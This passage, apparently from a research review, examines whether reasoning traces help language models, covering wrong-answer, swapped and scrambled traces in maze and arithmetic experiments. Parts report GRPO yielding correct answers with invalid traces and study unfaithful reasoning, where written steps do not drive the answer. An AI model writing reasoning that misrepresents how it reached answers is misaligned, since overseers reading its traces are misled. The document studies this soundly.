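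Results on mathematics were mixed, but on the general benchmarks, students trained on wrong-answer traces scored 10 to 15 points higher than those trained on correct ones. Tian and colleagues argue that students overfit to correct traces because these resemble one another, while mistakes are varied and encourage exploration. Overfitting is plausible because the students trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data.

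But many of these "wrong" traces may not contain a reasoning error. Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces in a category whose name, "Evaluation System", suggests that the grading was often at fault. If so, the correct and wrong sets may differ mainly in the kind of answer they contain. The correct set would have more answers that a program can easily check, such as single numbers, and a student trained only on those might answer multiple-choice questions in the wrong form. That would also explain why the mixture did as well as wrong-answer traces alone.

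Results from a second training set support this reading. When Tian and colleagues trained the students on MMLU questions instead, only 23% of the wrong-answer traces fell into the "Evaluation System" category, and almost half had logical errors. On mathematics, wrong-answer traces had an average advantage of just 2 points. On the general benchmarks, which now matched the training data, correct traces did better for four of the five students.

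## Mazes solved after training on other mazes' traces

Valmeekam and colleagues paired each training maze with the search record of another maze, chosen at random. Unlike wrong-answer traces, these swapped traces weren't even attempts at the right problem. In the main test, they worked slightly better than correct traces, producing 105% of the gain that correct traces gave over training on paths alone. In other tests, they did better by more than 30 points. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger, pre-trained model, swapped traces were no better than no traces, and on one kind of maze correct traces were much better than either.

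### Writing a search as text

The traces come from A*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell it calculates g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps left to the goal. In these mazes, h is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. The sum f = g + h estimates the length of a route from start to goal through that cell, and A* always explores the open cell with the lowest f.

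Here is a small maze:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | free | wall | free |
| Row 1 | free | free | free |
| Row 0 | start | wall | goal |

The trace has a "create" record for each cell that A* adds to the open list and a "close" record for each cell that it moves to the closed list. Each record gives the cell's column, row, g and h, with a "c" in front of the g and h values.

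| Records | f | What A* does |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c2, close 0 0 c0 c2 | 2 | Explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c3, close 0 1 c1 c3 | 4 | Moves up, the only way out |
| create 0 2 c2 c4 | 6 | Notes a cell further from the goal |
| create 1 1 c2 c2, close 1 1 c2 c2 | 4 | Explores this cell first, because 4 is less than 6 |
| create 2 1 c3 c1, close 2 1 c3 c1 | 4 | Continues right |
| create 2 0 c4 c0 | 4 | Finds the goal |
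| create 2 2 c4 c2 | 6 | Notes another cell further from the goal |
| close 2 0 c4 c0 | 4 | Closes the goal and stops |

The answer follows the trace and lists the path: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 0).

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced this format in *Beyond A\**, where they trained models from scratch to write the search and then the path. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, these models did far better than models trained on paths alone, which needed much more data to match even the weakest search-trained model. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the difference to computation a model can do while writing the search.

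A model can also improve on the search it learned to copy. In one experiment, a model wrote 32 traces for each of a set of box-pushing puzzles and was then fine-tuned on the shortest trace for each puzzle, if that trace led to an optimal solution. After three rounds, the model solved 93.7% of puzzles optimally, up from 90.8%, and its traces were 26.8% shorter than those of A*. The best traces for the model were therefore not exact copies of A*, although they still described the right puzzle.

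### Replaying a trace to check it

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that reads a trace from the beginning and carries out each record on its own open and closed lists. The table uses the small maze above to show errors that the program flags.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Malformed record | create 0 1 c1, with one number missing |
| Wall | create 1 0 c1 c1 |
| Not a neighbour | create 2 1 c3 c1, straight after closing the start |
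| Not on the open list | close 2 1 c3 c1, before any record creates that cell |
| Already closed | close 0 1 c1 c3, a second time |
| Lower f available | close 0 2 c2 c4, while (1, 1) is open with an f of 4 |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends after closing (2, 1) |

The program also flags a trace that follows all the rules but does not match the path written after it. The researchers count only the first error in each trace, since one bad record can make many later records fail.

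They check the path separately. It is correct if every move goes from a free cell to an adjacent free cell and the last move reaches the goal. It does not have to be the shortest path.

### Training and test mazes

The model uses the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture but starts with random weights. Its vocabulary has 944 tokens, which reduces its size to about 380 million parameters. The main training sets contain 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, and training lasts 250,000 steps. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion paper on trace length, describes nearly the same set-up with eight examples per step, which comes to about four passes through the data.

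The researchers trained one group of models on Wilson mazes and another on Searchformer-style mazes, then tested the models on 1,000 mazes of each of five types:

| Type | How the generator works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Joins up random walks after erasing their loops | One route between any two cells |
| Kruskal | Removes random walls between unconnected regions | One route, with many short dead ends |
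| Depth-first search (DFS) | Tunnels until stuck, then backs up | One route, with long corridors |
| Drunkard's Walk | Digs out cells along a random walk | Open chambers and loops |
| Searchformer-style | Turns 30% to 50% of cells into walls at random | Scattered walls and loops |

### Clean and swapped traces compared

Models trained on Wilson mazes solved 79.9% of Wilson test mazes after training on clean traces and 83.3% after training on swapped ones. The difference is 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of test mazes alone. The published repeat runs do not include these models, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie.

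The Searchformer-style models differed much more. The table shows the percentage of mazes they solved in the original runs, in a repeat with different starting weights, and in a third run with the traces shuffled differently.

| Test mazes | Clean | Swapped | Clean, repeat | Swapped, repeat | Swapped, new shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8 | 45.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 | 42.8 |
| Kruskal | 44.6 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 54.9 | 49.6 |
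| DFS | 19.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 30.7 | 28.8 |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1 | 95.4 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2 | 89.1 | 64.9 | 86.8 | 86.4 |

With the same starting weights, the swapped model did better on all five types both times, by 5 to 33 points. Its advantage on the last two types shrank from 33 points to about 22 in the repeat, but that is still far too large to be noise. None of the swapped models wrote a valid trace.

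These results include no Searchformer-style model trained on paths alone, so the share of gain retained is unknown. Valmeekam and colleagues included that baseline in an earlier experiment, reported in the first version of their paper (May 2025; the final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026). They trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes and tested them on Drunkard's Walk mazes. The swapped model solved 26.0%, the clean model 2.5% and the model trained on paths alone none.

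### Why an irrelevant trace might do better

A model trained on clean traces has to search the given maze, which can take thousands of tokens, while a model trained on swapped traces only has to write something that looks like a search. The table groups responses on the five test sets by the first error in the trace, as percentages of all responses.

| First error | Wilson-trained, clean | Wilson-trained, swapped | Searchformer-trained, clean | Searchformer-trained, swapped |
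|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed record | 35.8 | 10.1 | 31.1 | 4.5 |
| Closed a cell not on the open list | 10.2 | 59.4 | 18.0 | 61.4 |
| Entered a wall | 3.0 | 30.5 | 3.3 | 34.1 |
| Path did not match the trace | 8.2 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| No error | 42.6 | 0 | 39.7 | 0 |

The swapped models usually failed the check at once because their traces started from the wrong cell. But these models wrote far fewer malformed records than the clean models. A swapped trace doesn't depend on the maze, so an unfamiliar or complicated maze can't disrupt it. A real search can go wrong at any step, and it takes longer in a maze with many open cells.

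Valmeekam and colleagues report that the clean model often kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, without giving a correct path. The Wilson-trained clean model solved only 5 of 100 grids that had no obstacles between the start and the goal, and it often reached the limit on these too. The length of its traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the A* search on Wilson mazes, but only 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes.

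The swapped models may therefore have done better partly because they reached the answer more often. Comparing the two kinds of model only on mazes where the clean model completed a well-formed trace would show how much this contributed.

### Mixing the two kinds of trace

The researchers also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with only some of the traces swapped. Accuracy was highest when all the traces were clean or all were swapped, and lower in between. They conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

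A simpler explanation for at least some of the drop is that a model trained on a half-swapped set has to learn both kinds of trace from only 25,000 examples of each. Even with three quarters of the traces swapped, 30% of the model's correct paths came with a valid trace, so it was still searching some of the time.

They then trained these models further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GRPO rewards outcomes and does not check the traces. The table shows results on Wilson mazes, in per cent.

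| Traces swapped | Accuracy before GRPO | Correct paths with a valid trace, before | Accuracy after GRPO | Correct paths with a valid trace, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64.7 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 |
| 50 | 61.8 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 73.6 |
| 75 | 60.0 | 30.3 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

The model with the most swapped traces started lowest and finished highest. GRPO moved the first model towards valid traces and the third towards invalid ones, in each case the kind that made up most of its training data. This fits the idea that consistency helps. The abstract's claim that GRPO didn't improve trace validity is slightly too strong, since validity did improve in the model with a quarter of its traces swapped.

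### Reinforcement learning after clean traces

GRPO had a more striking effect on the clean Searchformer-style model. Its accuracy on Searchformer-style mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows where the gain came from:

| Share of all mazes (%) | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct path, valid trace | 45.6 | 38.7 |
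| Correct path, invalid trace | 10.6 | 50.4 |
| Wrong path | 43.8 | 10.9 |

All of the improvement came from correct paths with invalid traces. Counting first errors and successes together over the five test sets, malformed records fell from 31% to 22% of the total, while traces that closed a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. The model seems to have learned to write traces that break the rules of A* but still lead it to an answer.

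The clean Wilson model, by contrast, produced valid traces for about 98% of its correct paths on Wilson mazes both before and after GRPO. Rewarding only the path can therefore either preserve trace validity or reduce it, perhaps depending on how well the model could already carry out the search. The Searchformer-style model was failing on almost half of its own type of maze, so breaking the search rules could increase its reward more.

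### Do correct paths need valid traces?

Valid traces and correct solutions are closely associated when a model is trained on clean traces and tested on familiar mazes, although Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace is not a reliable sign of a correct solution. Before GRPO, 97.7% of the Wilson model's correct paths on Wilson mazes had valid traces, so about 2% of all its responses combined a correct path with an invalid trace. For the Searchformer-style model, between 81% and 93% of correct paths had valid traces on each of the five maze types.

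The evidence in the other direction is weaker. About one in six of the Wilson model's traces that followed every rule of A* led to a path that did not match the search. This figure includes unfamiliar mazes, where most of the errors probably occurred, but it shows that the model could complete a proper search and then write a path that did not follow from it.

Neither figure shows whether the clean model's traces were faithful, meaning that it used the search in them to find the path. The swapped models show that a network of this size can find paths without a valid trace, but the clean model could have learned a different method that relies on one.

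The researchers suggest that a trace may work as extra prompt text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a reader. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) go further and object to calling such text "thinking". The maze results are compatible with this view, but two features of the task could also explain why the swapped models did so well.

### A path is itself a series of steps

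The answer to a maze is a long list of cells. In the Searchformer data, the shortest path had to have at least as many steps as the maze is wide, so at least 30 in these mazes. Each cell the model writes becomes part of its input, so the model can work out the path one move at a time even if the trace before it is useless. Removing the content of the trace therefore still leaves some written intermediate steps, whereas it would leave none if the answer were a single number.

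Any legal route counts as correct, so in an open maze a model can often succeed by moving towards the goal and going around obstacles. That could help explain why the swapped model solved 95.4% of Drunkard's Walk mazes but only 29.0% of DFS mazes, where a wrong turn leads down a long corridor to a dead end.

Next-token training may explain why the model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0% of Wilson mazes, even if a model can find a path step by step. During training, the model sees the correct path so far and predicts the next cell. In a corridor, that cell is the only free neighbour the path hasn't just come from, so the model can predict most of the path without planning. Few tokens teach it which way to turn at a junction.

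Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, tested a different training method, which uses no traces. They hid random parts of the path and trained the model to fill them in from the rest, which requires it to predict several steps ahead. The table compares their model with those of Lehnert and colleagues on 30 by 30 Searchformer mazes, after training on 100,000 mazes. A path counts as correct only if it matches the reference path exactly.

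| Training | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, paths alone | 175 million | 19.3 |
| Next token, A* traces and paths | 175 million | 70.2 |
| Hidden parts of paths, no traces | 8 million | 85.5 |

Nolte and colleagues' model, like the others, writes the path one token at a time at test time. A model with less than a twentieth of the parameters can therefore solve these mazes without a trace if it is trained to plan ahead. The low score after ordinary training on paths doesn't mean that mazes require a written search. Some of the benefit of traces may come from better learning during training rather than from room to calculate at test time.

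The baseline also seems to depend on how the model was trained. In the first version of the maze paper, a model trained on 50,000 paths solved 35.1% of Wilson mazes, while the later model, trained on 500,000, solved 10.0%. More data should not make a model worse, so the 10.0% probably understates what training on paths alone can achieve. A better baseline would make the gain from traces smaller, but swapped traces would retain about the same share of it, because the clean and swapped models perform so similarly.

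### The same experiment with a pre-trained model

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary pre-training. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* records written as English sentences. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Test mazes | Before fine-tuning | Paths alone | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
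|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal | 1.5 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| DFS | 1.3 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Drunkard's Walk | 14.5 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

The researchers describe these results as preliminary support for their findings, since the model improved greatly after training on swapped traces. But it improved at least as much after training on paths alone. The model scored slightly lower with swapped traces than with paths alone on the first three maze types, and 23 points lower on Drunkard's Walk mazes. They acknowledge that the model may have seen maze problems in pre-training and only needed to learn the answer format.

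On Wilson and Kruskal mazes, all the trained models scored close to 100%, so traces had little room to help. DFS mazes are a better test. On these, adding correct traces raised the score by 21 points over training on paths alone, while adding swapped traces didn't raise it. Every correct path on DFS mazes also came with a valid trace. Swapped traces also lost their advantage on unfamiliar mazes, because correct traces did better on all five maze types.

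The content of the traces clearly affected this model's performance. The result is closer to what Puduppully and colleagues found in synthetic mathematics, where models trained on swapped traces did worse than models trained without traces. They suggest that their harder problems need more calculations in sequence, while a new type of maze only rearranges the walls in a grid of the same size.

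## Grade-school math with swapped and scrambled traces

On synthetic word problems, training on swapped traces worked worse than training on no traces. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model on traces taken from other problems, and it solved 81.7% of new problems. A model trained on answers alone solved 87.6%, and one trained on clean traces solved all of them. Training on traces with a short scrambled opening worked as well as training on clean ones. On problems harder than those in training, even the model trained on clean traces often wrote invalid traces before correct answers.

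### A problem and its solution

The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. It imitates GSM8K but leaves out difficult arithmetic and most of the everyday knowledge that word problems require. Here is an example, reworded to make it easier to read:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
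- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so any result of 23 or more is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. This keeps the numbers small, and most mistakes then come from choosing the wrong step rather than from miscalculating. The correct trace has five steps, each of which gives a quantity a one-letter name:

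| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee (w) | Given | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh (A) | 3 + w | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee (Q) | A | 21 |
| Organs per manatee (m) | Q + w = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh (z) | A × m = 336 | 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. The last two quantities do not appear in the problem, so the model has to know that ilea and salivary glands are organs and that it should add up their numbers. Each problem has an underlying graph of which quantities depend on which others, and the generator shuffles the sentences that describe it.

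The number of operations in the correct solution measures a problem's difficulty. Stating a given number, copying a value and combining two numbers each count as one operation, so the manatee problem has five.

Because the generator keeps the graph, a program can compare a model's trace with it. A valid trace has to pass four checks:

1. It defines every letter before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes.
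3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The last step defines the quantity that the question asks for.

The second check compares names rather than values, so the trace would fail if the model added A and w to get the organs per manatee, even though A and Q are both 21. The program ignores how a step combines its inputs, so it passed one trace in which the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile, and answered 22 instead of 20.

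Puduppully and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 124 million parameters from scratch, generating new problems of up to 15 operations throughout training. They tested each model on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, up to 23 operations. Because multiplying by zero gives zero, 14% to 16% of problems have the answer 0. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so scores near that level are not evidence of ability.

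### Why 81.7% is a poor score

The table shows answer accuracy in per cent.

| Operations | Clean traces | Swapped traces | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15, as generated | 100.0 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 96.9 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 36.6 | 58.2 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
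| 23 | 58.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Short problems account for most of the 81.7%. The generator picks two random numbers from 1 to 15 and uses the smaller as the number of operations, so almost half of the test problems have four or fewer. A model of this size can solve nearly all of those without a reasoning trace. If every length from 1 to 15 were equally common, the swapped model would average about 63%, the answers-only model 71% and the clean model almost 100%.

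With the answers-only model as the baseline, the share of gain retained is −48% on the standard mixture and −6% at 15 operations. A second training run of the swapped model gave similar scores, 79.9% and 19.1%. The researchers report no second run of the answers-only model, so chance could explain a gap of five points. But the answers-only model did better than the swapped model at every level from 5 to 15 operations, with the largest gap, 22 points, at 10 operations, so swapped traces probably did some harm.

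On problems with 20 or more operations, both models score only slightly higher than a model that always answers 0. By contrast, the maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues often did better on unfamiliar mazes after training on swapped traces than after training on clean ones.

Swapped traces with as many operations as the correct trace were no better. A model trained on them scored 81.4% on the standard mixture and 19.2% at 15 operations.

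Two published examples show what the swapped model writes. One problem is about a shark's bones. The other is to find the total number of Gila monsters and skinks in a reptile house with 13 Gila monsters and 4 more skinks than Gila monsters, which is 13 + 17 = 30, or 7 modulo 23. The model answered both correctly, but before each answer it wrote nearly the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, in which every value was 0.

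This near-repetition makes sense because nothing in a problem helps predict a randomly swapped trace. When the model always outputs its most probable next token, as it did in these tests, it tends to write the same generic text for every problem, so the trace works much like a row of filler dots.

### Scrambling the start of a trace

In another experiment, the researchers merged the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the sentences in each training trace into one block and shuffled its tokens, leaving the rest intact. At the 30% setting, the block for the manatee problem covers the first two of the five sentences. It still contains the numbers 18 and 21 and the letters w and A, but no longer shows which letter has which value.

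The block always ends at the end of a sentence, so short traces are damaged more than the setting's percentage suggests. At the 10% setting, the block contains 21% of the tokens on average. The table shows answer accuracy in per cent.

| Sentences shuffled (%) | Tokens shuffled (%) | 1 to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
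| 10 | 21 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30 | 29 | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 45 | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 75 | 61 | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No trace (answers alone) | – | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model at the 10% setting matched the clean model at every level. Its two-point lead at 23 operations is too small to be meaningful, since two clean models trained the same way differed by more than ten points there. At 15 operations, the model at the 30% setting kept 68% of the gain from clean traces, and the model at the 50% setting kept 25%. At 23 operations, the model at the 30% setting kept only 25%, so the same corruption did more harm on harder problems.

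At 75% and above, the models did worse than the answers-only model even on the standard mixture. On problems with 20 or more operations, they mostly failed to stop writing, so their near-zero scores reflect missing answers more than wrong ones. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models also did worse when trained to write a fully shuffled explanation before the answer than when trained on answers alone.

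None of the models trained on shuffled tokens wrote a valid trace, but a single shuffled block is enough to make the whole trace invalid, even if every later step is right. At the 10% setting, almost four fifths of each training trace is still an ordinary derivation of the right problem, including the steps that lead to the answer.

The shuffled part also loses little at that setting. The first step of a correct trace can't depend on an earlier one, so it usually repeats a number from the problem. If that number is hard to find in the block, the model can look it up in the problem. Larger blocks include calculated values, which the model can't look up.

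The model can apparently still get some of those values from the block. In one example at the 30% setting, the readable part of the trace uses the letters B and K, which it never defines, with the values 13 and 22. Both values appear in the block and are correct for the quantities the model needed at those points. In another example, the model needed 19 but used 5. Both numbers were in the block, and the mistake led to a wrong answer. The block seems to work as an unreliable store of intermediate results, although two examples can't show how often the model uses it this way.

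A gentler corruption of iGSM traces can improve accuracy. In a second *Physics of Language Models* paper (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues inserted wrong steps, each followed immediately by its correction. Models trained from scratch on these traces became more accurate than models trained on the same number of tokens without errors. Within a reasonable range, adding more errors increased the gain, even when about half of the steps had an error inserted. The models still rarely made mistakes when writing their own solutions. However, this corruption leaves the full derivation in place and teaches the model how to recover from a mistake.

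### Invalid traces from a model trained on valid ones

The clean model saw only valid traces in training, so any invalid trace it wrote was its own mistake. The table shows how often these invalid traces came with correct answers. The last column counts invalid traces that the program can read, that define their letters before using them and that have correct arithmetic. Finding the errors in these traces requires comparing them with the problem.

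| Operations | Correct answers (%) | Of these, with an invalid trace (%) | Of these invalid traces, passing the surface checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 78.1 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 12.5 | 63.2 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 21.4 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 51.2 |

At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of these traces were visibly defective, usually because the program couldn't read them. Another 377 looked sound but used the wrong quantity in a step. None of the 750 contained an arithmetic error.

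The answers were usually correct by luck. In 234 of those 377 cases, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step gave the same result. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. One problem required the number of cells in a cheetah. The model multiplied the number of mitral valves in the cheetah by the number of cells in a different organ, but there were no mitral valves, so the result was 0 either way.

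Such luck is more common in iGSM than in most mathematics because iGSM has only 23 possible values and many zeros, so two different quantities are often equal. Invalid traces do become more common as problems get harder, but the 31.6% figure depends on this arithmetic and is a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere.

Valid traces were also still more likely to come with a correct answer. At 23 operations, 94% of them did, compared with 32% of invalid traces. A correct answer was much weaker evidence that the trace was valid.

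Some of the drift may come from an unusually weak clean model. Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid, and reported 76.8% accuracy at 23 operations. By the same rule, Puduppully and colleagues' model scored 39.7%, and 41.3% after twice as much training. At most 23.2% of the solutions from Ye and colleagues' model could have had a correct answer but an invalid trace, so its share of correct answers with invalid traces must have been lower than 31.6%.

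Scoring answers and traces together also makes it impossible to tell how often a correct answer follows a flawed derivation. The accuracy figures in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) have this limitation because the paper uses a similar rule for similar problems.

### Do these models plan?

Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never calculated anything unnecessary. On the manatee problem, such a model would leave out the walruses. The researchers concluded that the models work out which quantities the question requires before they start writing, and then calculate only those.

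They supported this conclusion with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's hidden states. A probe applied before the model started writing its solution could predict whether a given quantity was necessary. Its accuracy was 99.8% on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on those with 23.

But the training traces never included unnecessary steps either, so the model could have learned to be concise by imitation. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training a model on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40.2% of its valid traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. Since 37.8% of the problems contained nothing unnecessary, the new model skipped almost none of the unnecessary steps.

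When a tenth of the training traces were free of unnecessary steps, the share of necessary steps in the model's output rose to 73.9%. A model that copied the proportions in its training data would have reached about 44%. Imitation therefore matters a great deal, but the model was more concise than its examples. This may be because the model always chose the most probable next token during testing. Every training trace includes the necessary steps, while some leave out the unnecessary ones, so a necessary step is more likely to be the most probable choice.

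Training on the longer traces may also have helped on hard problems. At 23 operations, two models trained on them scored 68.7% and 67.0%, while three clean models scored between 47.3% and 58.5%. The longer traces gave those two models practice writing solutions with more than 15 operations.

Puduppully and colleagues also point out that every training question asks for the final quantity in a chain of calculations, one that no other quantity depends on. A model could avoid irrelevant steps just by following the chain to its end. To separate this habit from planning, they kept the text of each problem but asked for a different quantity. For example, if the manatee question asked only for salivary glands, the model would not need to calculate the total number of organs.

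On problems generated with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities belonged to the chain for the original question, although quantities from that chain made up at most 28% of those available. The model evidently tended to work towards the kind of question it had seen in training.

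Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the models' conciseness comes from how the questions are posed. This goes too far. Over 90% of the correct answers to changed questions still had no unnecessary steps, so the model usually did adapt to the new question.

Ye and colleagues had run the same kind of test and found similar lapses, which they attributed to planning errors. In more than half of these cases, their probe had also marked the unnecessary quantity as necessary. Puduppully and colleagues didn't repeat the probing. Their results weaken the argument that short solutions show planning, but not the evidence from hidden states.

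## How much noise makes a model stop using its trace

A model trained on corrupted traces may learn to answer without using the trace it writes, depending on the corruption. If the training traces have nothing to do with their problems, a model that ignores their content gets a lower training loss. If the traces are only partly wrong, the outcome depends on whether the trace or the problem predicts the answer better. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) demonstrated this in very small transformers in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* There is little evidence yet from larger models.

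### Traces that are independent of the problem

Let x be a problem, y its answer and t the trace between them in the training text. If t comes at random from another problem, it is independent of both x and y, and

p(y | x, t) = p(y | x)

The left side is the best prediction of the answer from the problem and the trace, and the right side is the best prediction from the problem alone. Training minimises the average of −log q(y | x, t), where q is the model's prediction, which is lowest when q equals p(y | x, t). A model that reached this minimum would therefore make the same prediction for a problem whatever the trace contained.

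Real models don't reach the minimum loss, but training pushes them toward it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after half of the unrelated traces and 0.5 after the other half. Its average loss is 0.40. If it gave the right answer a probability of 0.7 every time, its loss would be 0.36. Because the logarithm is concave, letting unrelated text change the prediction always raises the average loss above what the model would get by giving the average probability every time.

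This argument applies only to a trace's content. A model can ignore the words and still use the hidden states at those positions to work on the problem, as it can with dots. A model that ignores its trace may still get the answer wrong. If it can't solve a problem without written steps, it has to guess, which is roughly what happened to Puduppully and colleagues' swapped model on long problems.

Shuffled and partly wrong traces are different because they depend on the problem. In the pens example, a trace with shuffled tokens still contains 48 and 39, and one with a mistake in the last step still contains 48. A perfect solver wouldn't need even a clean trace, since the problem determines the answer. But a network that can't reliably calculate 4 × 12 − 9 in one pass can lower its loss by using the numbers in the trace, even if some are wrong. How unreliable can the numbers get before the model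 does better to work from the problem?

### Noise in the problem and noise in the step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong studied this with chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the problem, the second is a single reasoning step, and the last number is the answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The numbers in each problem are random, and the second operator is either plus or minus.

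The researchers corrupted some of the training chains in two ways. With probability e₁, they replaced one of the problem's first two numbers with a random one. With probability e₂, they replaced the first number in the written step. They always kept the original chain's answer.

| Corruption | Problem | Step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 9 − 19 | 18 − 19 | 96 |
| Noise in the problem | 2 × 40 − 19 | 18 − 19 | 96 |
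| Noise in the step | 2 × 9 − 19 | 55 − 19 | 96 |

Most corruption experiments leave the problems intact. Here, the problems contain noise that represents the errors and ambiguities of real text, so the reasoning step is sometimes right when the problem is wrong.

A model can get the answer in two ways. In *stepwise reasoning*, it calculates the answer from the written step, regardless of the problem. In *skip-step reasoning*, it calculates the answer from the problem and ignores the step. Both give the same answer on clean chains, so you can't tell from the output which one the model used.

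An intervention can distinguish a stepwise model from a skip-step one. The researchers let the model write its step, replaced the first number with a random one and checked whether the most likely answer changed. If 18 − 19 becomes 55 − 19, a stepwise model answers 36, while a skip-step model still answers 96. The answer stays the same close to 0% of the time for a stepwise model and close to 100% of the time for a skip-step one.

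The noise levels determine which method is more accurate. Leaving aside rare coincidences, there are four cases:

| Corrupted part | Probability | What gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) | Both |
| Step only | (1 − e₁)e₂ | The problem |
| Problem only | e₁(1 − e₂) | The step |
| Both | e₁e₂ | Neither |

The problem and the step disagree in the last three cases. The step is then the better guide if e₁(1 − e₂) > (1 − e₁)e₂, which simplifies to e₂ < e₁, meaning that steps contain noise less often than problems do. If 1% of problems and 10% of steps contain noise, for example, the problem is right in 91% of disagreements and the step in 8%.

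### When the models switched

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer from scratch for each combination of noise levels, using 2 million chains and about 16 passes through the data. Problem noise had four levels, from 1% to 50%, and step noise ranged from 0.1% to 90%.

At each level of problem noise, replacing the step almost always changed the answer until step noise reached a threshold. Above that threshold, the share of unchanged answers rose sharply. The threshold was higher than e₁, so the models kept using the step at some noise levels where the problem was more reliable. With 1% problem noise, the threshold was between 1% and 10% step noise.

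Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to the model's preference for simpler rules. Calculating 18 − 19 takes one operation, while 2 × 9 − 19 takes two. Without noise, both expressions predict the answer perfectly, so the loss doesn't favour either. The model still used the simpler one, which supports their explanation.

The model might have used the step only because that step was closer to the answer. To check, the researchers swapped the two expressions, putting 18 − 19 first and 2 × 9 − 19 just before the answer. The model still relied on 18 − 19.

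They also tried harder problems of the form (a + b) × c − d, in which the step replaces two operations instead of one. Models trained on these tolerated more noise in the step before they switched to skip-step reasoning. The modulus of 29 used for these problems seems unlikely to explain the result, since smaller sums and products should make the problems easier to solve directly.

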